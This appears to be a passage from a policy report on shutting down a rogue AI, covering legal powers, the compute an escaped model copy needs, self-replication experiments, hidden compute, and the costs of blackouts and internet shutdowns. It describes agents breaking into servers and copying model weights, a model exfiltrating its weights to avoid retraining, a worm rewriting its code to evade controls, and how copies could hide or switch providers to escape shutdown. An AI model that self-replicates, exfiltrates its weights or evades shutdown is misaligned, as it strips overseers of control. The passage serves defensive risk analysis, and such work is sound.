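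If the AI threatens the grid itself, however, Section 215A of the same act lets the president declare a grid security emergency over a malicious electronic attack that endangers critical electrical equipment. The energy secretary can then order emergency measures from the owners, operators and users of that equipment. These might include disconnecting a data center that was the source of the attack, but nobody has tried this, and lawyers could argue over whether an AI system can act with malice and whether the data center counts as a user. The section would not apply to an AI system that only stole data or quietly copied itself to other computers, and none of these American powers would apply to the same model in a data center in Europe or Asia.

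## Copies that run outside the developer's data centers

Officials can order a shutdown only at sites they know about. A copy of the model may be running somewhere they haven't checked, on machines its developer doesn't own. Whether such a copy defeats the shutdown depends on how much equipment it needs, how much harm it could do with that equipment, and how hard it is to set up.

### What one copy needs

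A working copy needs the weights, enough chips to hold them, electricity, a network connection, and either money or unauthorized access to someone else's machines. Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral AI, is a useful example because anyone can download its weights. Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4* (2026) gives its size as 1.05 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up the weights. If each parameter takes up one byte, the requirements are roughly these:

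- Weights: 1.05 trillion bytes, or about 1 terabyte.
- Network: 8.4 trillion bits at 1 gigabit per second take 8,400 seconds, or about 2.3 hours. After that, sending and receiving text needs very little capacity.
- Chips: eight Nvidia H200s with 141 gigabytes of memory each hold 1,128 gigabytes, which leaves nearly 80 for the work in progress.
- Power: eight chips at up to 700 watts each draw 5.6 kilowatts, and the rest of the server brings the total to around 10.

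One byte per parameter is a compressed format. At two bytes, even the company's previous flagship, with 675 billion parameters, needs 16 H200s, according to the hardware calculator on ApX's *Mistral Large 3* page. But compression usually reduces a model's ability only slightly. Mistral Large 4 also uses only 52 billion of its parameters for each piece of text it produces, so a single server can run it at a useful speed.

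A small business could afford to rent the chips. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) puts the price of renting two H100s, which are slightly older chips, at $5 to $8 an hour. At that rate, eight would cost $20 to $32 an hour, or about $175,000 to $280,000 a year.

A server of this kind draws about ten kilowatts, roughly as much as a fast home charger for an electric car. The computers at Colossus 2 can draw 946 megawatts, enough for about 95,000 such servers. Shutting down that site would remove all of that computing power but would not affect a copy running in somebody's server room.

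### What a small copy cannot do

A copy on eight chips could not train its own successor from scratch. Mistral AI's *Mistral 3* reports that the company trained its previous flagship on 3,000 H200s. If that took two months, which is only a guess, the same job would take more than 60 years on eight chips, even if they had enough memory. Adjusting an existing model takes far less computing, so a copy on eight chips might still change its own behavior.

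The AI also could not make many copies of itself without using a lot of equipment. A thousand copies would need 8,000 chips, 10 megawatts and at least $20,000 an hour in rent. Someone would have to pay that rent, or many owners would have to miss unauthorized work on their most expensive machines. If the AI stayed small enough to hide, it would lose most of the speed and number of copies that made it dangerous in a large data center.

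The limits are less reassuring if the harm requires little computing. One server can handle many conversations at once, so a single copy could run several agents that break into computers or put pressure on people. If a shutdown leaves such a copy running, some danger remains, though much less than before.

### Experiments with self-replication

The UK AI Security Institute tests AI models for the skills that self-replication would require. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers 11 simplified tasks from a larger set that includes buying computing power from a cloud company and passing identity checks. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 percent. The top models were good at getting money and computing power but struggled to install themselves on new machines and stay there.

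These tests check each skill separately. According to UK AISI, a model that cannot do all the tasks probably cannot replicate, but passing them all would not prove that it can.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a test at the Shanghai AI Laboratory that gave models a reason to make copies. Researchers told each model that it was running a service on a cluster of machines and had to keep the service available. An automated process then kept removing the running instances. To succeed fully, the model had to start a separate copy of the service that the process was not targeting. Of 21 model versions, all from mid-2025 or earlier, 14 never did. The most successful, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did so in 70 percent of trials. Several models kept adding instances where the process was removing them.

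This resembles the coffee robot more than a survival instinct, because the researchers had told the models to keep the service going. The models also controlled the cluster from the start, so they didn't need to break into anything. Their copies ran in the same cluster, and cutting its power would have stopped them along with the originals.

Air and colleagues at Palisade Research tested breaking into a server and copying a model onto it in a single task. They told an agent to get into a server that had a planted security flaw, transfer a model's weights and controlling program to it, and start the model there. They counted a run as a success if the new copy answered requests. The open-weight Qwen models copied themselves. Claude and GPT agents cannot access their own weights, so they copied Qwen's.

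| Model | Runs | Refusals | Working copy, when it did not refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 0 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 43 | 6 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 40 | 4 | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 50 | 3 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | 127 | 42 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 82 | 46 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 124 | 77 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 33% |

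The break-in was easy, and Claude Opus 4 took full control of the target server in every run, but it rarely got the copied model working. Opus 4.6 was far better at moving a huge file and starting the software, the later steps that models had struggled with in the British tests a year earlier.

The copies could also make copies. In one demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B started on a rented machine in Canada and spread to machines in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes. Nobody intervened after the first instruction, and the researchers stopped the chain after the third copy. In laboratory runs with the larger Qwen model, the success rate fell to 9 percent for the second copy and 6 percent for the third.

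A worm built at the University of Toronto and other institutions spread more widely (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, 2026). The researchers ran it 15 times in an isolated network of 33 virtual machines, for seven days each time. On average it copied itself to 20.4 machines, or 62 percent of the network. It used an open-weight model that fits on one chip. By reading published advisories, it also exploited three flaws that became public after the model's training had ended. Nicolas Papernot, one of the researchers, told AFP that such a worm would be hard to stop.

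Most of the machines an attacker might capture are too weak to run such a model. On those, the worm installed only its controlling program, which sent requests to captured machines with suitable chips. If one of these stronger machines failed, the requests went to another. Turning off a single machine would therefore not stop the worm, but turning off every machine that could run the model would leave the rest without a model to direct them.

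### From test networks to defended ones

Both research teams made the break-ins much easier than they would usually be on a company network. Every machine in the worm experiment had at least one planted flaw, and none had active defenses. Palisade's targets also lacked usual protections such as intrusion detection, and they stored login details where real websites rarely keep them. The agents received the name of each target, and each target had chips that could run the model. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory would be finding machines that are reachable, poorly protected and powerful enough.

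A simple calculation shows how much this matters. A population of copies grows only if each copy makes more than one new copy, on average, before someone shuts it down:

new copies per copy = (hours it survives ÷ hours per attempt) × success rate

If an attempt takes one hour, the upper end of Palisade's range for a single replication, a copy with a 33 percent success rate needs to survive for about three hours to replace itself. If only one target in a hundred is suitable, the rate falls to 0.33 percent and the copy needs nearly 13 days. Air and colleagues cite a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intrusion, so the population would slowly shrink. An agent that could reject unsuitable targets in a few minutes would do much better. This rough estimate suggests that defenders can stop the growth without finding every copy immediately.

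Reviews of the evidence have been cautious. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, AI systems could not yet combine the necessary abilities over long periods in real environments. Three months later, Palisade's chain of copies combined several of these abilities, but for less than three hours and on machines prepared for the purpose. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) rated the evidence for autonomous replication "speculative" because the two studies they assessed had conflicting results. Their October review covered systems only up to mid-2025, so it omits the steepest improvement in Palisade's table.

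The break-in at Hugging Face suggests that real defenses are a smaller obstacle for the strongest models. OpenAI's agents gained administrator access at a working company with its own security staff. But hundreds of them worked together on OpenAI's computers. An AI that escaped to a single stolen server would lose that support and might have to switch to a weaker model that fits there.

Bill Gates's claim that AI systems do not yet "autonomously grab computers" was therefore out of date when he made it, since the agents at Hugging Face had already taken over computers without being told to attack that company. His claim that AI systems do not yet defy shutdown still fits the evidence. Those agents stopped when their runs ended, and public accounts of the incident do not describe any agent that set up its own copy elsewhere and kept it running against its operators' wishes. UK AISI had also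 seen no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its tests up to 2025.

### Copies that need no escape

Gates was talking about machines acting by themselves, but a person can also put a model beyond its developer's reach, most easily by downloading it. Mistral Large 4 and the Qwen models are on computers around the world because their developers released them, and no developer can recall every copy. If Mistral AI lost power at every site it uses, other people's copies would keep working.

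UK AISI estimated in 2025 that open models were between four and eight months behind the best closed ones, depending on the measure. If that gap has held, open models could match the closed models of July 2026 between November 2026 and March 2027. Once an open model is released, its developer's safeguards offer limited protection because users can remove them quickly and cheaply. If a dangerous ability appears first in a closed model, there may be only a few months when a shutdown can still reach every copy of any model that has it.

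Open release also has safety benefits. Outside researchers can study the models, and defenders can run them without depending on a foreign company. Guan and colleagues suggest adapting their worm to find and repair security flaws. But these benefits don't make a released model easier to withdraw, so the decision about whether people will ever be able to shut it down has to come before release.

Theft can put a closed model in the same position. In February 2023, Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and within about a week someone posted them on a public file-sharing network. The weights of the best closed models are more valuable, and their owners guard them more closely. One defense is to limit how fast data can leave the machines that hold them. Copying out a one-terabyte file would take more than nine days at 10 megabits per second, compared with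 a little over two hours at 1 gigabit per second, so the security team would have much longer to notice.

A model might also try to copy its own weights. In a 2024 experiment that Air and colleagues cite, researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. The model then copied out its weights in 35 to 80 percent of trials, compared with 0.5 percent without that training. The researchers had staged the opportunity, so the result is evidence about the model's inclination, not the security of Anthropic's real weights.

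An agent may not need its own copy of a model's weights if its controlling program can switch to another company's model. Thinh Nguyen, the law professor who compared the model to an actor, told USA Today that a model without this program has no personality and so cannot be rogue. He thinks people have to shut down the controlling program, which may be spread across several computers. His claim about the model goes a little too far, since the model supplies the reasoning and some models behave worse than others. But stopping one company's model would not be enough if the agent's instructions, stored notes and passwords remained and a different model could continue the task.

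Switching still has drawbacks. The agent needs an account with the second company and a way to pay for it, or access to someone else's account. The second company can close that account, and its model may refuse to help. In Palisade's tests, GPT-5.4 refused in more than half of its runs, while Opus 4.6 refused in a tenth. An agent could avoid those refusals by switching to a compliant open model, but it would then be less capable. Opus 4.6 produced a working copy about four times as often as the larger Qwen model.

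Companies would have to cooperate to cut off an agent that keeps switching from one company's services to another's, and they have no established way to do it. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, points out that many agents on the open internet carry no identity that others can check. An agent banned by one company can present itself to the next as a newcomer. No single organization could enforce a shutdown on a population of such agents, and it is unclear whether a company that interrupted other people's services to stop them would have legal protection. The company that deploys an agent can limit the problem beforehand by capping the agent's total spending and the number of copies it may start, but these caps work only while the agent uses that company's accounts and machines.

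### Where a copy could hide

All these copies need chips, and the authorities who would order a shutdown do not know where every suitable chip is or what it is doing. The chips they can't account for are called hidden compute. Computing can be missing from a dataset without being hidden. Epoch AI's supercomputer dataset leaves out most of the world's AI computing, but much of the missing information exists and has not been gathered in one place. Cloud companies know where their own machines are, and a government could demand their records.

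Small installations are harder to trace. PJM's new registry of large power users covers those that use 50 megawatts or more, enough to run 5,000 servers like the one in the Mistral example, not counting cooling. A single server looks much the same on an electricity bill as other small commercial equipment. Guan and colleagues ran their worm on two kinds of Nvidia chip. Chips in the same product classes have shipped in the millions over four years, to universities and ordinary companies as well as cloud providers.

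If the world had the equivalent of 10 million H200 chips and officials could not locate 1 percent of them, the missing 100,000 could hold 12,500 copies of Mistral Large 4, at eight chips per copy. But most of those chips would already be in use by owners who could turn them off, and an AI system would have to find the chips and gain access to them. Hidden chips matter most when their owners would protect the copy or never notice it.

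Smuggled chips are harder to trace than most. US prosecutors have charged several people with illegally exporting Nvidia chips to China, so some chips are not where the maker's sales records would place them. The total is uncertain because some smuggling goes undetected. The buyers presumably want the chips for their own work and would have no reason to lend them to a rogue AI, but they would also be unlikely to tell an American official what was running on them.

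Rented machines are easy to get, and Palisade's chain of copies used machines from three rental companies. But each company knows which computer a customer is using and can switch it off in minutes. A copy on a rented machine is safe from shutdown only while its payments go through and nobody connects the account to the emergency. After an alarm, rental companies could also look for customers who have transferred large amounts of data or just started running a model, although plenty of legitimate customers do both.

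Home computers are numerous and hard to inspect, but they can run only smaller models. Qwen3.6-27B can fit on a top gaming graphics card. Mistral Large 4 would need at least 33 cards with 32 gigabytes each, and if they were in different homes, the internet connections between them would make the model very slow. Uploading its weights from one home at 20 megabits per second would take almost five days.

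### How long a cleanup takes

Older worms show how long copies can survive when thousands of separate owners have to remove them. Conficker began infecting Windows computers in November 2008, a month after Microsoft released a patch for the flaw it exploited. It reached millions of machines, and security companies were still finding infected ones more than a decade later. Many of the owners had never installed the patch or didn't know anything was wrong.

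The WannaCry worm locked the files on hundreds of thousands of computers in May 2017 and disrupted British hospitals. It had a kill switch, apparently by accident. Before doing any damage, each copy checked whether a certain web address existed. A security researcher registered the address within hours, and copies that could reach it stopped. That ended the worst of the outbreak without anyone cutting power, but it did not clean the machines or repair the flaw the worm exploited. In August 2018, a variant halted production at factories of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced AI chips.

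A worm that carries a capable model should in some ways be easier to find than Conficker, a small program that could sit unnoticed on almost any office computer. A copy of a large model takes up hundreds of gigabytes and keeps expensive chips busy, and the owners of those chips usually monitor their use. Responders could start with the machines that can run such a model, which are still a small fraction of the computers on the internet.

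Repairing the machines would be harder. Owners could protect themselves from WannaCry with one update because it always used the same flaw. The Toronto worm looked for a different way into each machine, and it could retake machines that people had already cleaned. Guan and colleagues also saw it rewrite its own code to get around security controls, which they had not designed it to do. They contained it with barriers outside the virtual machines, where the worm could not alter them. The owner of an ordinary computer has no such barrier and may have to disconnect the machine and reinstall everything on it.

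No one has recorded how long it takes to clean up after an escaped AI. OpenAI needed ten days to find every running version of one model, even on its own computers. Searching computers that belong to thousands of owners in many countries would probably take months, and some copies might survive for years, as the Conficker worm did. Those copies will die out if people shut them down faster than they can replace themselves; otherwise, their number will start to grow again once people stop looking.

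## Cutting power to whole regions and what blackouts cost

If officials know that copies of a dangerous AI are running somewhere in a region but cannot find the machines, they could cut off electricity to everyone there without needing the consent of the machines' owners. Homes, water pumps and traffic lights would lose power immediately, but many data centers could run for days on their own generators.

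### How operators black out an area

Grid operators already use load shedding to save a grid that is short of power. The operator works out how many megawatts of demand to remove and gives each local utility a share. The utility then opens breakers at its substations, and each breaker cuts off a line that supplies a neighborhood. The utility normally spares lines that serve hospitals and moves the outage to a different area every hour or so.

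When a freeze disabled power plants in Texas in February 2021, operators ordered more than 10,000 MW of demand off the grid within about an hour. Automatic load shedding works in seconds, because relays disconnect blocks of customers as soon as the grid's frequency falls too low, but it does not always prevent a blackout. In Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025, the automatic systems disconnected customers but could not stop a collapse driven by excessive voltage, according to the *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators.

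To black out a whole region, operators would also have to separate it from its neighbors so that the disturbance did not spread. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) describes how a grid under extreme stress can break into "islands", each of which has to balance its own supply and demand. Operators can create an island deliberately by bringing the flow on its border lines close to zero and switching those lines off. They then disconnect customers and power plants inside the island in matching amounts.

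The 2003 blackout covered an area with 61,800 MW of demand. Disconnecting that much demand in steps of 1,500 MW every 15 minutes would take about ten hours. Operators might go faster if they reduced supply and demand together, but this is risky because disconnecting customers raises the voltage. In Spain, rising voltage made generators disconnect, which raised it further. That grid went from normal operation to total collapse in less than 90 seconds, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*.

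### The machines that stop last

The order in which things stop is nearly the reverse of what officials would want:

| Time without grid power | What stops |
|---|---|
| At once | Homes, traffic lights, elevators, many water pumps, computers without backup |
| Minutes to hours | Servers that have only batteries, many mobile phone masts |
| One to four days | Data centers and hospitals, if nobody refuels their generators |
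| When the gas supply fails | Sites with their own gas turbines, such as Colossus 2 |

The Iberian blackout lasted up to 16 hours in parts of Spain. The Barcelona data center with more than 30 hours of fuel could have run through it. Other data centers store enough fuel for 96 hours, so a blackout would have to last more than four days to stop them, and the authorities would have to keep fuel tankers away. But if the authorities know which buildings the tankers supply, they can send people to switch those buildings off and leave everyone else's power on.

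A blackout would work better against copies running on small machines, such as office computers or a gaming computer at home. Offices and homes rarely have generators, and these machines are the hardest for officials to find. A copy that still had power might also lose its internet connection as network equipment failed.

A power cut does not delete an AI's weights, and some servers would restart by themselves when electricity returned, as they did at Nebius. The blackout would therefore stop the AI only until power came back, unless owners checked their machines before reconnecting them, and most owners would not know what to look for.

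### What past blackouts cost

The blackout of 14 August 2003 hit an area of about 50 million people in eight US states and Ontario. In New York City, 413 subway trains stopped with some 400,000 passengers aboard. Parts of the United States waited four days for power, and parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week. A group representing large industrial users of electricity estimated the US cost at $4 billion to $10 billion, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force. Canada's economic output fell 0.7 percent in August, with a net loss of 18.9 million working hours.

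During the 2021 winter storm in Texas, operators had to keep as much as 20,000 MW of demand off the grid. Many of the lines still in service supplied hospitals and other essential users, so operators could not rotate the outages as planned, and some people spent days in freezing homes. The cuts also worsened the shortage because some of them hit gas facilities that fueled power plants. Officials could easily repeat that mistake if they blacked out a region in a hurry. The Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas reported estimates of $80 billion to $130 billion for the total economic loss, which includes storm damage.

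The Iberian blackout affected more than 50 million people, but it was much shorter and came on a mild spring day. The Spanish employers' association CEOE put Spain's loss at about €1.6 billion, and analysts at RBC Capital Markets put the total at between €2.25 billion and €4.5 billion.

Nigeria's national grid collapsed twice within a week in January 2026. On the 27th, generation fell to zero at about 11 a.m. and all 11 distribution companies lost their supply, according to Nairametrics' *National grid collapses again, plunges Nigeria into nationwide blackout* (2026). Many Nigerian businesses own generators because the grid fails so often. The generators make each blackout less costly for them, but would also make a deliberate blackout less effective at shutting down computers.

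| Blackout | Longest outage | Deaths | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| US and Canada, 2003 | About 4 days | About 90 in New York City (estimate) | $4–10 billion in the US |
| Texas, 2021 | About 4 days | 246 (official), 426–978 (estimate) | $80–130 billion, including storm damage |
| Spain and Portugal, 2025 | About 16 hours | 8 (official), about 150–170 in Spain (estimates) | €1.6–4.5 billion |

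### Why estimates of deaths exceed official counts

An official count covers only the deaths that somebody has linked to the blackout. The link is clear when a family dies of carbon monoxide poisoning from a generator, but when a 90-year-old dies of heart failure after climbing seven flights of stairs, a doctor may record only the heart failure. Researchers therefore calculate excess mortality, which is the number of people who died minus an estimate, based on other years, of how many would have died without the blackout.

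*Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage* (García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) put expected deaths in Spain at 3,483 for the three days that began with the blackout. Civil registries recorded 3,630, an excess of 147. But the 95 percent confidence interval ran from −35 to 330, so there may have been no extra deaths. The excess was only the twelfth largest among the 162 overlapping three-day periods compared.

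*Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* (Konstantinoudis and Riou, 2026) estimated 167 excess deaths in Spain over the same three days, with a plausible range of 28 to 300. The official count was seven. The study found no clear excess in Portugal. Its model was trained on 15 years of data and accounted for temperature, public holidays and the pandemic. Because both studies count largely the same deaths in Spain, their similar totals are weaker confirmation than two independent estimates would be.

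Over the full week, Spain's estimated excess deaths fell to 72, with a range that included zero. Konstantinoudis and Riou suggest that some very frail people died only a few days earlier than they otherwise would have. If so, the figure of 167 overstates the blackout's lasting effect.

The evidence from the 2003 New York blackout is stronger. *Lights out* (Anderson and Bell, 2012) compared deaths during the blackout with the number expected from a model based on data from 1987 to 2005. Accidental deaths rose by 122 percent and deaths from disease by 25 percent, for a total of about 90 extra deaths. *Health Effects of Coastal Storms and Flooding in Urban Areas* lists Anderson and Bell's possible explanations, including stopped elevators, slower ambulances, closed pharmacies and the August heat.

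Older people in care are especially vulnerable during blackouts. *Association of Power Outage With Mortality and Hospitalizations* compared Florida nursing homes that lost power after Hurricane Irma with homes that kept it. Residents without power had roughly 25 percent higher mortality after seven days and about 10 percent higher after 30. Because all the homes went through the same hurricane, the comparison helps separate the effect of the outage from that of the storm.

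### The value of lost load

Economists estimate the cost of outages using the value of lost load, which is the cost to users of each kilowatt-hour they wanted but did not get. They may calculate it by asking customers what they would pay to avoid an outage, or by dividing a business's output by the electricity it uses. The results range from a few dollars per kilowatt-hour for many households to hundreds of dollars for some small businesses, so any single figure for a country is a rough average.

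The United States uses about 11 terawatt-hours a day, or 11 billion kilowatt-hours. At $10 each, a national blackout would cost:

11 billion × $10 = $110 billion a day

That is more than the US economy produces in a day, which is roughly $85 billion. The loss can exceed economic output because people also lose food, heating and safety, which output does not fully measure.

The 2003 blackout offers a rough check. If all 61,800 MW had been lost for 24 hours, users would have gone without about 1.5 billion kilowatt-hours, so a cost of $4 billion to $10 billion works out to about $3 to $7 per kilowatt-hour. The true figure was probably higher, because many areas got power back within a day and the cost leaves out Canada. Ten dollars per kilowatt-hour is therefore a reasonable assumption for a short blackout.

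The figure of $10 per kilowatt-hour is too low for a long blackout. In Texas, even if 20,000 MW had been missing for three full days, the shortfall would have been 1.4 billion kilowatt-hours, or $14 billion at that rate, a fraction of the estimated loss. The storm would have caused some of the remaining damage without the blackout, but many pipes burst because homes had no heating.

The costs grow because the systems people fall back on start to fail too. Within hours, phones stop working and refrigerated food starts to spoil. *Power Outage Preparedness and Concern among Vulnerable New York City Residents* recounts that in New York in 2003, buildings with more than six floors lost the pumps that supply their drinking water. After a day or more, water treatment plants and hospitals need more diesel, but filling stations cannot pump fuel without electricity. Ambulances and repair crews then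 run short of fuel too, and some of the damage becomes permanent.

If each missing kilowatt-hour costs $10 on the first day and the figure rises by $5 each day after that, a four-day national blackout would cost 11 billion × ($10 + $15 + $20 + $25), or $770 billion, compared with $440 billion at a constant $10. The rate of increase is a guess, because no modern economy the size of the United States has been without power for four days.

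### Restarting a dead grid

Most power plants need electricity to start, for their pumps, fans and controls. After a total blackout the grid cannot supply it, so operators use a procedure called a black start:

1. A plant that needs no outside power, often a hydroelectric dam, starts on batteries or a small diesel generator.
2. Operators connect it to a nearby line and a few customers, and keep supply and demand in balance on this small island.
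3. The island supplies the electricity that larger plants need to start.
4. Operators add customers in small blocks as more plants come online. If they add too many at once, the island collapses and they have to begin again.
5. When two islands are running at the same frequency and exactly in step, operators join them, and repeat this until the grid is whole.

The recovery in Spain and Portugal shows how long restoring power takes when the equipment is undamaged. The local times below come mainly from ENTSO-E's preliminary chronology (2025). The number of electrical islands in Spain comes from Power Peak Digest, and the share of demand restored comes from Red Eléctrica (2025), Spain's grid operator.

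| Time | Step |
|---|---|
| 12:33 | Both grids collapse |
| 12:44 | The first line from France carries power again |
| 13:04 | The link to Morocco is back |
| By about 13:30 | Several Spanish hydroelectric plants begin black starts |
| 15:30 | Eight islands are running in Spain |
| 16:11 and 17:26 | Portugal's two black-start plants succeed after failed attempts |
| 18:36 | The first line between Spain and Portugal reopens |
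| 00:22 | Portugal's transmission grid is complete |
| About 04:00 | Spain's transmission grid is complete |
| 07:00 | Spain has restored 99.95 percent of demand |

Spain's recovery depended heavily on outside help. Black starts, which restart power plants without electricity from the grid, failed in several parts of the country, including Galicia, Cantabria and Andalusia, and operators had to power those parts from neighboring areas, Power Magazine reports. If officials blacked out all of western Europe to stop an AI, Spain could not draw power from France.

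A long blackout would also drain the backup power that operators need for a restart. In the 2025 blackout, phone systems failed within hours at some power plants and local distribution companies. The investigators recommended that grid operators and key plants have communications that can run for at least 24 hours in a blackout, but a shutdown meant to outlast data center generators would take four days or more. The batteries that let operators control breakers at unpowered substations often last less than a day. The Texas grid came within minutes of total collapse in 2021, and ERCOT officials warned afterwards that a collapse could have left people without power for weeks or months.

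With planning, operators could keep black-start plants, hospitals and waterworks running on small, isolated parts of the grid during the blackout, then restart the rest from there. They could also refill fuel tanks beforehand if they had time. But a copy of the AI in one of those powered areas would keep running too, so officials would need to search them first. A restored grid can also fail again, as Nigeria's did within a week, although that grid has long-standing weaknesses and is a poor guide to stronger ones.

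### When it would be worth doing

By the decision rule for shutdowns, the probability needed is the cost of acting divided by the loss averted. A region that uses 60 GW on average would lose about $100 billion in four days, at the same rising prices as in the national example. If the AI threatens to cause $2 trillion of damage, the results are:

| Four-day blackout | Cost | Share of damage averted | Probability needed |
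|---|---|---|---|
| One region | $100 billion | 50% | 10% |
| One region | $100 billion | 5% | 100% |
| Whole United States | $770 billion | 50% | 77% |
| Whole United States | $770 billion | 25% | Not worth it even if certain |

A threat ten times as large would divide every threshold by ten, so a blackout could make sense against an AI that was about to kill millions of people. But most of the AI's copies would have to be inside the blacked-out area, on machines with little backup power, and officials would need some way to deal with those copies before restoring power. Officials would also need to have run out of less damaging options, such as isolating the region's networks.

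AI copies are unlikely to stay within one region, because they spread over the internet, where distance hardly slows them. Palisade's chain of copies reached four countries in under three hours. A regional blackout is more plausible against an AI confined to an isolated network, though its operators would probably know where that network was.

Michael Vermeer of RAND did not include blackouts when he examined ways to counter a rogue AI that had spread around the world. He wanted measures with global reach that the United States could in theory take alone and at short notice, so he considered an electromagnetic pulse, a global internet shutdown and specialized AI tools. No country can shut down other countries' grids by ordering its own operators to cut power.

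A deliberate blackout would do less harm if hospitals stored more fuel and waterworks could run without the grid. These preparations would also help in any other blackout. Gruetzemacher (2026), who proposes a framework for responding once an AI is outside human control, treats the preparedness of infrastructure and institutions as part of the response, alongside containing the AI.

In October 2019, the California utility PG&E cut power to more than 700,000 homes and businesses while the grid itself was healthy, because high winds might have caused its lines to start wildfires. This is a precedent for deliberately blacking out a large area, but it differs from cutting power to stop software on a customer's computer because the hazard was PG&E's own equipment and state rules allowed the shutoffs.

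Grid operators and the energy secretary have emergency powers to protect the US grid, but these would be a weak basis for blacking out a region because of an AI that wasn't interfering with the grid. After the 2003 blackout, the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force recommended protecting operators from lawsuits and retaliation when they cut power to some customers under approved guidelines, so that they would act quickly to save a failing grid. An engineer ordered to black out a working grid would have good reason to get legal advice first.

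## Cutting the internet: national shutdowns and a global one

Disconnecting a region from the internet would do far less damage than cutting off its electricity. People would keep their lights, heating and running water, and hospitals would not need their generators. But the AI would have electricity too, so it would keep running on every machine it already occupied, and it could still spread to others on the same local network.

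An AI cut off from the internet would lose contact with everything outside its own network. It could not send its weights to a new data center, exchange messages with copies elsewhere or break into distant computers. An agent whose controlling program reached its model over the internet would stop working.

A small leak would undo only part of this. A link of 10 megabits per second would need days to send a large model, but a 300-word message is about 2,000 bytes, or 16,000 bits, so the link could carry about 600 such messages per second. A single satellite terminal that officials overlooked could therefore be enough for existing copies to coordinate.

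### How networks find one another

The internet consists of tens of thousands of separate networks, each belonging to one organization, such as a phone company, a university or a cloud provider. Each network announces to its neighbors which addresses it can deliver traffic to, and the neighbors pass the announcement on. If a network withdraws its announcements, the others no longer have a route to it, even though its cables and computers still work.

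These addresses are strings of numbers. When someone types a website's name, the domain name system looks up the matching address. Twelve organizations operate the 13 root servers at the top of this system, through nearly 2,000 copies around the world. Most lookups never reach the root servers, because internet providers save and reuse earlier answers.

Networks also have to connect physically, and many do so at exchange points, buildings where companies link their equipment. Large companies have private lines between their sites. Undersea cables carry more than 99 percent of the traffic between continents, as Vermeer (2025) reports in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*.

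A government can disconnect a country by making its networks withdraw their routes, by filtering traffic at the border, or by having equipment switched off. Filtering is the most flexible method because officials can let chosen users through.

### Egypt and Afghanistan

Governments often interfere with internet access. In *KeepItOn Internet Shutdowns 2025* (2026), the digital rights group Access Now documented 313 shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, up from 304 in 2024 and 289 in 2023. The total includes blocks on particular platforms, and 75 shutdowns continued into 2026, according to The Wire (2026). National blackouts are rarer, but they are the closest precedent for disconnecting an AI.

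Egypt's government cut off most of the country from the internet on the night of 27 January 2011, during mass protests against President Hosni Mubarak. It ordered a handful of large internet providers to disconnect, and most Egyptian networks withdrew their routes within about half an hour. One smaller provider, whose customers included the stock exchange, stayed online for several more days. Some people used landlines to dial into internet providers abroad.

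The shutdown lasted five days and cost an estimated $90 million, according to Brookings' *From the Arab Spring to cheating students in India* (2016). The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, reached that figure by valuing the blocked telecom and internet services at about $18 million a day. The estimate left out losses in other industries, such as tourism and online retail.

A nationwide internet shutdown began in Afghanistan on 29 September 2025, two weeks after the Taliban had started cutting off individual provinces to "prevent immorality". Doug Madory, an analyst at the network monitoring company Kentik, told DW that the country has no national filter like China's, but that the Taliban can order telecom companies to disconnect. In *Nationwide Internet shutdown in Afghanistan extends localized disruptions*, Belson (2025) found that the number of main address blocks that Afghan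 networks announced fell by two thirds in 20 minutes and kept falling for another 90. Kabul lost its traffic about half an hour after the other regions.

For 48 hours people could not make mobile calls or send text messages either, according to the United Nations' *Out of reach* (2025). Banks and airports closed. But CBS News (2025) still heard from sources who had Starlink, a satellite internet service. Dawn's *Mobile and internet restored across Afghanistan* reports that people in Herat and Kandahar traveled to border towns to pick up Iranian and Pakistani signals. A teacher near the northern border told RFE/RL that she had bought an Uzbek SIM card.

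The Taliban government denied banning the internet and blamed worn-out cables, according to The National's *Mobile and internet networks return to Afghanistan after nationwide shutdown* (2025). That is hard to believe, since some telecom companies had warned their customers in advance. A Taliban official also said the group's supreme leader had ordered the shutdown and its prime minister had ended it, according to Afghanistan International's *Internet Restored On Prime Minister’s Orders, Says Taliban Official* (2025).

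### Iran's two shutdowns

Iran shut down the internet for about 90 million people twice in 2026. The first shutdown began at 8 p.m. local time on 8 January, during nationwide protests. Traffic fell by nearly 90 percent in half an hour and reached effectively zero after two and a quarter hours, according to measurements by the internet company Cloudflare in *What we know about Iran’s Internet shutdown* (Belson, 2026). Traffic did not recover properly until 27 January.

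The second shutdown began on 28 February, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and lasted 87 days. Cloudflare (2026) found that traffic fell to well under 1 percent of its earlier level. SBS (2026) reports that the monitoring group NetBlocks called it the longest national outage on record, but Madory (2026) notes in *Iran's Internet Blackout* that Libya had a blackout of nearly six months in 2011.

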